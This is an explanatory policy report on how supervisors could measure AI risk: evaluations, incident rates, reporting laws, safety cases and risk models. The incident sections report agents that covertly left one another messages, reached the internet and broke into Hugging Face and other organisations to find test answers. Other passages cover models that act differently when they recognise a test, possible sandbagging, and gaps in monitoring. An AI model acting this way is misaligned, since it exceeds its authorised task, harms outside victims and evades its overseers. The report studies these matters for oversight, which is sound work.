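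Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) intervened in models' written reasoning. Models misbehaved covertly less often when their reasoning described the situation as a test, and more often when it did not. A good test result may therefore overstate how well a model behaves outside tests.

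According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found no flagrant misbehaviour in early versions of the model but declined to give a formal assessment. The model's outputs so often included remarks that it was probably being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much without a good deal more work. A bank can make its balance sheet look stronger before a reporting date, but its examiners can return the following week and look at the same accounts. Evaluators have no equally simple way to see how a model behaves when it does not detect a test.

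### How developers' frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations, they recorded a score, a supporting quotation and their reasoning. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The "best of all" column below combines the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion:

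| Area | Best of all | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

A company that adopted all of these best practices would score 54% overall. Its score would be lowest in risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes thresholds, so companies have the least to learn from one another there.

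Measurable limits on risk were rare. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, quantitative or qualitative. Most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so if every company lowered its standards together, none would appear less safe than before.

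The grades apply to written frameworks, and a company may be more or less careful than its framework promises. The scoring also involved judgment, and the criteria were based on an ideal framework from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors. A different group might well have given different grades, but it would have found the same numbers missing from the companies' documents.

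The law may discourage companies from setting specific capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A violation would be much easier to prove if the company had promised to stop at a particular score than if it had promised to respond "as appropriate."

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

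The model had not breached any public numerical limit set by OpenAI. People at the company looked at the results, judged them unacceptable and gave up a product launch, so test results can change an expensive decision without a ratio. Relying on fixed limits might have worked less well, because nobody may have thought to set one for the faults that the tests revealed.

However, outsiders had to take the standard on trust. They could not tell how far short the model fell, whether another developer would have released it, or whether OpenAI would make the same choice if a rival were about to overtake it. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, there was no public limit that anyone else could use to check whether the model had improved enough.

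## Incident counts and incident rates

Capability and alignment tests measure what an AI system does in situations set up for it. An incident is something the system does to people or computers outside those tests. Counting incidents would start a loss history and might reveal faults that nobody had thought to test for. But one developer may have more incidents than another only because it runs ten times as many agents, so a supervisor needs a rate to compare them.

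### What a rate needs

incident rate = incidents of a given severity ÷ amount of use

People can argue for years about what counts as an incident. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

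A severity scale stops a deleted test file from counting as much as a power cut. It has to grade either the harm that occurred or the harm that could have occurred, and these can differ widely. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident caused very little harm, but the agents gained administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers.

The denominator could be agent runs (one run is one attempt at a task), hours of operation, or tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The choice can reverse a ranking, as it does for these two imaginary developers:

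| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 | 10 |
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Average length of a run | 6 minutes | 10 hours |
| Incidents per 100,000 runs | 1 | 10 |
| Incidents per 100,000 hours | 10 | 1 |

Hours seem fairer for agents that work for days, but a model that did the same work twice as fast, with the same number of incidents, would have twice the hourly incident rate. All three denominators are also easy to inflate. A developer could halve its rate by adding an equal amount of harmless work.

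A supervisor could check the denominator of an incident rate by having examiners make their own estimate and comparing it with the company's. *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of a supervised AI company by Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a similar check. Every quarter the company tells the government what share of its computing power goes to autonomous research and what share of the output people review. Examiners based at the company file their own estimates, and a large gap between the two sets of figures leads to questions.

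### Counting the agent escapes of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they left one another messages in a service that stored software packages, used that service to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the break-in happened on July 11, and OpenAI itself detected suspicious activity on July 19.

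OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In one of the six runs, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

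These events produce very different totals depending on who counts them and in what unit:

| What is counted | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reportable under California law | 0 | 0 |
| Incidents in the European Commission's inquiry | 1 | 1 |
| Incidents by the company's own count | 1 | 3 |
| Outside organisations affected | at least 2 | 3 |
| Agents or runs in the attacks | about 700 agents | 6 runs |

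The figure of 700 agents comes from Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, which also reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board. The second organisation in OpenAI's column is a customer of the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in the attack on its systems, according to KQED. An OECD incident monitor lists all three of Anthropic's break-ins in one entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026).

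Each unit suits a different question. Someone working out compensation would count organisations, while an engineer looking for the cause might count Anthropic's misconfiguration once. Runs are the natural unit for estimating how often a model misbehaves, but four of Anthropic's six runs involved the same scenario and victim, so the six are not independent evidence.

### What the law requires developers to report

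The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Its voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets out how to comply. The corresponding laws in California and New York are Senate Bill 53 and the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, violations of fundamental rights and disruption of critical infrastructure | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds |
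| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Denominator required | No | No | No |

The EU deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. California also requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

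California requires only four items in an incident report, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York requires the same four, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The EU Code calls for much more, including the chain of events, an analysis of the cause, and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. Nobody could calculate an incident rate from the required reports, because none of the three regimes requires developers to state how much their models were used.

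The American definition also excludes most events that a supervisor would want to hear about early. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this requirement among the changes made to narrow the bill. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to produce it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

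The Hugging Face incident might have met some of these conditions, but Arnold and Llerena doubted that it met all of them. In August, a state official told a legislative hearing that the incident had not reached the reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether risk has increased, without the investigation that a report is supposed to start. They would require developers to report surprising events, advanced capabilities in dangerous fields and security failures, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

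### What the public had learned by December 2026

California's Office of Emergency Services has a portal for incident reports. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The incident reports and assessment summaries are confidential. The office's first annual summary of incidents is due on January 1, 2027, and a state list, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none filed as of August. The annual summary will be anonymised, so the public will not learn which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) noted for the news site CalMatters.

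The lack of published reports is therefore not evidence that no incidents occurred or that developers are obeying the law. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

A national count of next year's incidents may include some of them three times, because a developer might have to report the same incident in California, New York and Illinois, which has passed a similar law. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Sharing reports would also make duplicates easier to remove.

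In Europe, the AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient and sent both companies requests for information in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

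*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these events. The Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. If the exemption applies, the European total could also be zero. The Commission could instead treat the escapes as failures to assess risk properly.

### Rates from developers' own monitoring

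Anthropic's review is one of the few public sources with both a numerator and a denominator. Six runs out of 141,006 is 4.3 per 100,000, and three incidents is 2.1 per 100,000. Even if the incidents were independent, there are so few that the 95% range for the incident rate is about 0.4 to 6 per 100,000.

These figures describe Anthropic's tests during that period, including the misconfiguration, and do not measure how often its models would break into a real system given the chance. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but did not publish how many of those runs used the misconfigured machines. If only 1% did, the six runs would be about one in 235 of those with an open connection.

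OpenAI uses a different method for its internal coding agents. A monitor built on one of its language models reads each session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and passes suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). Blockchain News reported that in March the monitor covered more than 99.9% of this traffic, reviewed sessions within 30 minutes and graded cases by severity. The 99.9% is the share of sessions that the monitor read, so it does not measure how often the agents misbehaved.

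The monitor also caught every case that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. If employees had reported 30 cases, for example, the monitor could still be missing up to about 10% of similar ones, by the 3/n rule. It could be missing a larger share of the misbehaviour that employees do not notice.

OpenAI did not run its monitors on the July cybersecurity tests. An incident rate for its internal coding agents could therefore have been accurate, with almost complete coverage, and still have omitted the company's most serious known incident of the year. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Outside reviewers have found gaps in developers' monitoring of their own agents, so a low count may only reflect limited monitoring.

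After the incident, OpenAI estimated how often agents had misbehaved during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for it. OpenAI used monitors to search for unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems, and both became more common as training went on. It had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the same search before July would probably have found less misbehaviour.

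A model's incident rate also depends heavily on its instructions and tasks. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack computer systems during the cybersecurity test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved before. A developer could therefore greatly reduce its incident rate by dropping the hardest tasks, even though customers might later ask for something just as hard.

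### Why better reporting raises the count

Anthropic started its review on July 23 and had found all three incidents by the next day, the earliest dating from April. Its count of known incidents rose from zero to three, though its models' behavior had not changed. The two victims Anthropic had reached when it published its findings had not noticed the break-ins, so a system that relied on complaints would probably have missed them.

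Suppose a developer has 100 real incidents a year. If its monitor catches half of them in the first year and 90% in the second, the reported total rises from 50 to 90. A supervisor who penalised this increase would be punishing the developer for improving its monitor. The supervisor could instead ask evaluators to plant staged misbehaviour in the logs and measure how much of it the monitor flags. If the monitor catches 90% of the planted cases, 90 reports would correspond to about 100 real incidents, provided that the planted cases are no easier to spot than real ones.

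Finding a problem is also of little use if nobody passes it on. In the Future of Life Institute's survey *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI said that its incident response included escalation thresholds. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant, and OpenAI resumed the tests.

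### Breach reports and software flaws

Statistics from outside the AI companies avoid some of these problems because they do not rely on the company that caused an incident to detect it. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven in the spring. At the spring rate, the regulator would have received at most about 107 reports over those 16 days, so more than 720 need another explanation.

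AI probably explains a good part of the increase. Many of the breaches are thought to involve it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). But a single break-in at a shared software supplier could also produce hundreds of reports, one from each customer, and companies may have searched their systems more carefully after the summer's news. The agency considers the AI-assisted attacks faster and cheaper than earlier ones but not novel, so a victim may be unable to tell from its logs whether AI was involved.

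Supervisors would also struggle to link a breach to a particular developer. Attackers have used cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, and other models through illegally resold access. A government could therefore learn from the Japanese figures that attacks are increasing, but not which company's safeguards are weak.

The second statistic is the number of newly recorded software flaws. It passed 100,000 by mid-November 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The increase makes up more than half of the year's flaws, so if VulnCheck is right, AI is responsible for at least a quarter of them.

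Defenders account for much of this. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Finding and fixing a flaw makes software safer, although it raises the count. However, fixes can lag well behind discoveries. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found with AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

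The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but the number of recorded flaws has grown. If the share held in both years, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the 100,000 flaws recorded in 2026 and fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. The 2026 figure may be higher, since attackers have had little time to use flaws recorded in the autumn. These figures don't measure how many attackers used AI or how much damage they did.

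### Near misses and rare disasters

The aviation industry learns from events that cause no damage. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to confidentially report near misses and mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, so reports do not go straight to the regulator. Staff remove names before sharing the reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

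Aviation uses confidential reports to find out what is going wrong and official counts to measure how often it happens. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, keeps separate statistics on runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. It grades them by severity, and the most serious category short of an accident is a narrowly avoided collision. It can calculate a rate by dividing the total by the number of take-offs and landings, which control towers already count.

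AI could have something similar. In its summary of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the law firm Farella Braun + Martel mentions a public incident registry like those in aviation and pharmaceuticals as one option. A near miss might be an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment. With protected reporting, the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' behaviour in May might have warned other developers seven weeks before the company's alarm went off.

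Recording near misses does not solve the problem of predicting disasters. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for every serious workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion. The injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery was falling before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. Slips and falls have little to do with the pressure in a distillation tower, but an independent panel later found that BP had mistaken the falling injury rate for evidence that the refinery's industrial processes were safe.

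A lower incident rate doesn't necessarily mean a lower chance of catastrophe. An AI developer might cut both its incident count and its rate by 90% by training its agents not to delete files by mistake, without making them any less likely to break into another company. Banks had the same problem when they tried to estimate their worst operational losses from smaller ones.

Small events are more useful when they could lead to a large one by the same route. OpenAI's agents used the package service to get online in May, gained administrator access to it in June and used the service's replacement to reach Hugging Face in July. Each step was evidence that the next was possible. A supervisor could require a developer to investigate the first such event and show that the route is closed before resuming its tests. That trigger would need a clear definition and an active monitor, but not an incident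 rate.

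## Safety cases and the parts of them that can be scored

A test score or an incident count describes one aspect of an AI system, so somebody still has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough to release. In a safety case, a developer writes down the reasoning for that decision so that others can check it. A safety case is an argument rather than a number, but a supervisor could count or grade some of its parts.

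### How a safety case works

Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot that knows enough biology to help someone make a weapon. Its main claim might be that the release will not make individuals or small groups significantly more likely to cause mass deaths. (This is close to the standard for the whole industry in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).) The developer divides the claim into sub-claims and gives the evidence and the known doubts for each:

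| Sub-claim | Evidence | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks almost all dangerous requests | Hired attackers got past it twice in 2,000 hours | Attackers may invent a new method after release |
| Staff quickly catch anyone who gets past the filter | Staff caught 18 of 20 staged attempts | A real attacker may use many accounts |
| Nobody can steal the model and run it without the filter | An outside firm failed to break in | The firm did not try bribing an employee |

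The argument connects the sub-claims to the main claim. Here, the argument is that anyone who wants the model's help must either use the company's service, where they face the filter and the staff, or steal the model. If there is another way to use the model, such as an internal version with no filter, the argument fails even if all three sub-claims are true.

Safety cases come from heavy industry, especially in Britain. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that operators be required to show a regulator why their platforms were safe, instead of only following detailed rules. Regulations made in 1992 barred operators from running a platform unless the regulator had accepted its safety case.

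*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases in their research and safety frameworks. Anthropic published a trial safety case in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible".

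At the time, Anthropic's policy required such a case only after a model crossed a capability threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would have liked (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on the risk of sabotage even though it had decided the model was below the threshold.

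### Anthropic's change of policy

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic now lists the precautions it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and separately lists those the whole industry should take, which it does not promise to take alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

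The recommendations for the industry ask each developer for a "strong argument" that it has contained a particular risk. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It also acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment. A supervisor who adopted this standard would avoid enforcing a badly chosen limit, but a developer could not know in advance what would satisfy the supervisor.

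Version 3 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. For each main threat, a report describes what the models can do, how they behave, what safeguards the company uses and how much risk remains. Anthropic must explain whether the benefits justify that risk and disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in its previous report. A supervisor could use those disclosures to check whether the company had done what it said it would.

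Anthropic's own experts write the report, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the board, then receive a copy. They have to approve it only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on how its risks compare with those of its competitors.

Anthropic must arrange outside review if the trust requests it, or if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits so much that the public could not properly judge the risk. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. It also thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain commitments it will not follow. That is fair, but nobody outside Anthropic can reject a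 Risk Report the way a regulator can reject an oil platform's safety case.

When Anthropic announced version 3, it wrote that the reports would "quantify risk", but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its main conclusions in words. The section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, argues for eight main claims, with ratings such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The change in rating indicates that the risk rose, but not whether it grew by half or tenfold.

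People can also agree on a verbal description of a risk while disagreeing about its probability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but one side could have had a probability of 1 in 100 in mind and the other 1 in 10,000.

### The arithmetic of confidence

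*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats confidence as the probability that the argument adequately supports the main claim, and compares estimating it to estimating a 95% chance of rain. Forecasters can check whether it rained on about 95 of every 100 days for which they gave that figure, but nobody has a comparable record for AI safety cases.

Without such a record, an analyst can estimate the probability of each sub-claim and combine the estimates. If the main claim depends on ten independent sub-claims and each is 95% certain, then:

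probability that all ten hold = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Murray and colleagues point out that high confidence in a main claim requires extremely high confidence in every sub-claim that supports it. For a main claim that rests on ten sub-claims to be 99% certain, each sub-claim would have to be 99.9% certain, since 0.999¹⁰ is about 0.99.

A result of 60% means a 40% chance that at least one sub-claim is false, not a 40% chance of disaster. The system might be harmless even if a sub-claim is false. For example, a chatbot's filter may be weaker than its developer thinks, but no one may ever try to build a weapon with the chatbot's help.

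The sub-claims are rarely independent, because the same team often runs the tests behind them and makes the same assumptions. With ten sub-claims that are each 95% certain, the relationship between them matters a great deal:

| Relationship between the sub-claims | Probability that all ten hold |
|---|---|
| No two can be false together | 50% |
| Independent | 60% |
| One shared weakness, plus independent doubts | 86% |
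| All true or all false together | 95% |

In the third row, there is a 4% chance that the model deliberately does badly on tests, which would make every sub-claim false. The remaining doubts are small and independent. The overall figure is higher than 60% because failures tend to occur together rather than independently across the ten sub-claims. This assumes that the analyst included the shared weakness in each 95%. If the analyst overlooked it, the true figure would be about 57%.

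Shared weaknesses raise the risk when a developer relies on several protections and needs only one to work. Suppose a filter and a monitor each miss 1% of attacks. One attack in 10,000 gets past both if their misses are independent, but it could be one in 100 if both miss the same attacks.

Anthropic's August report contains an argument of this kind. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that it has missed a severe fault affecting its models' behaviour in most situations. It bases this rating on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of the actual training process, and alignment tests. None of the four alone supports a stronger rating than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

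Suppose someone initially thinks such a fault is 50% likely, and each line of support, taken alone, divides the odds by three. Four independent lines would cut the probability to about 1.2%, but four that repeated the same information would cut it only to 25%. The actual lines overlap to some extent, because Anthropic often treats the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence, and this works only if its models cannot hide what they are doing. That they probably can't is itself one of the report's eight claims.

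Before a supervisor could require 95% confidence in every safety case, developers would need a common method for handling dependence between the parts of a case. Otherwise, two developers could make the same estimates for each part and report very different overall confidence.

### What a supervisor could count

Scoring the parts separately is less ambitious, and Anthropic has already tried something similar. For Opus 4.6, it graded how strongly each protective factor reduced the risk along each route to sabotage, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes. A supervisor could count or grade five things:

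1. the share of known hazards that the case covers;
2. the hours and independence of outside testing;
3. the measured failure rate of each safeguard;
4. the number of unresolved doubts;
5. the time since the developer gathered the evidence.

A supervisor needs a list of hazards to calculate the share covered. Anthropic's August report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that the main threats do not include cyberattacks, although he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. If a supervisor's list had those three hazards and cyberattacks, the report would score 75%. That percentage would count minor and major hazards equally and leave out any hazard not on the list. Lists are a weak point across the industry, since most organisations do not systematically write down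 how people might misuse their systems, according to Ziosi and colleagues. A developer allowed to write its own list could also raise its score by splitting an easy hazard into several.

Hours of outside testing are easy to count, but they differ in value. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for its pre-release assessment. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee, and on what it knew about earlier models. For the previous version, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Another hundred hours on the same tasks would have added little, because METR needed harder ones.

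Automation makes hours even harder to compare. Anthropic aimed to build a system that found ways past its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic announced in October that it had met this goal, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September. Counting only human hours would leave out this testing, but the testing shouldn't count as outside work, because Anthropic built and ran the system. Independence needs its own grade, based on who pays the tester, who chooses the tests and who can change the published findings.

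A safeguard's failure rate is the closest of the five to a bank's default rate. For a filter, it is the share of dangerous requests that get through, but it covers only requests the filter checks. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are probably less dangerous than the general public, but no test of the filters would have revealed the gap.

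A filter's coverage can matter more than its accuracy. If a filter misses 1% of the dangerous requests it checks but checks only 95% of them, about 6% get through. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% lowers that total only to about 5.1%, while checking every request lowers it to 1%. An average failure rate can also hide a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a filter on almost any request. Once someone publishes such a method, the old average is a poor guide to how often the filter will fail.

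Counting unresolved doubts rewards developers for keeping quiet. Anthropic's August report has four headings under its limitations, including the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their abilities change suddenly with scale. A rival that admitted no doubts would score better. A supervisor could instead ask reviewers to add their own doubts and count those the developer had failed to answer, although one serious doubt could still matter more than ten small ones.

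The age of the evidence is the easiest of the five to measure. Anthropic's August 14 report covered its models as of July 15. METR's reviews of two of its sections followed 97 and 113 days after July 15, and by then Anthropic had newer models. But age does not measure how much has changed. A year-old inspection of a locked server room might still be valid. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only six days after July 15, and the disclosure gave every developer a reason to reconsider evidence that was less than a week old.

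These five scores should stay separate, because a supervisor who averaged them would let a developer make up for an unprotected service with extra hours of testing.

### Objections and replies

A developer usually writes a safety case because it wants to release something, so it has a motive to start from the conclusion that the system is safe. This has happened in other industries. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had also left more than 40% of the hazards open, and the air force could have learned more from that figure than from the safety case's argument.

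Outside reviewers can catch weak arguments too. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was "very low". Because the models had done so well on the available tests, the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR noted in its updated review. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to 17% of their colleagues might disagree, at 95% confidence. METR did think later evidence supported the conclusion. A supervisor should grade the argument separately from the conclusion, because a developer that was right for poor reasons may be wrong about its next model.

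Reviewers may hesitate to criticise a company that controls their access. METR tested Mythos 5.1 without pay, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But they had seen only the company's internal version of the risk report, not the evidence behind it.

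The terms have improved since METR gained its employee-like access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also states that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic in November is better evidence of independence than that rule. METR wrote that the company's July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. But readers could not judge who was right because Anthropic had redacted parts of METR's wider assessment. A public supervisor could choose the reviewers and decide what they may publish.

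The last objection is that a safety case expires with the model it describes, but only part of it does. A new model requires new evidence about what it can do and how it behaves, but it does not invalidate evidence about the locks on the data centre or which services run the filter. A developer could mark in advance which sub-claims would need rechecking for each new model, and repeat only that work. This would include some evidence about safeguards, because a more capable model may evade a monitor that caught its predecessor.

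Anthropic's policy partly deals with this. The company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. But Anthropic decides what counts as significant. A supervisor could remove that discretion by requiring an updated case whenever a developer replaces a model, however small the developer thinks the change is.

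## Estimates of the probability and cost of harm

A bank estimates its expected losses by multiplying how often borrowers default by how much it loses when they do. A risk model applies similar arithmetic to AI. It traces the steps from a hazard (say, an AI model that can exploit software flaws) to a harm (a company that loses its data), and gives each step a probability or a size. The result can be a sum of money per year, which is easier to compare with a limit than a safety case's "very unlikely". But the result is only as good as the estimates behind it, and for AI most of those are expert guesses.

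### SaferAI's six steps

The nonprofit SaferAI has developed one of the most detailed methods. Murray and colleagues divide it into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. In cybersecurity this gives about 560 combinations, which analysts reduce to a few using historical records and common sense.
2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm each success causes.
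3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the value of each factor if attackers had no useful help from AI.
4. Pick indicators of how capable an AI model is, usually benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

Suppose 100 criminals each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000:

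expected harm = 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $10 million a year

If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the total is about five times as large (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), or $51 million. No single change looks dramatic, so it is better to multiply the factors than to judge each one separately.

Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the four estimates is off by a factor of two, and all the errors point the same way, the total will be off by a factor of 16, so the true figure could be anywhere from about $600,000 to $160 million. If the errors are independent, some will usually cancel out, and the total is more likely to be within a factor of four. But an expert who overrates AI will probably overestimate its effect on every factor.

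The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many thousands of times. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so an expert who is pessimistic about every factor stays that way in the simulation. The output is a range of totals, with a probability for each part of the range.

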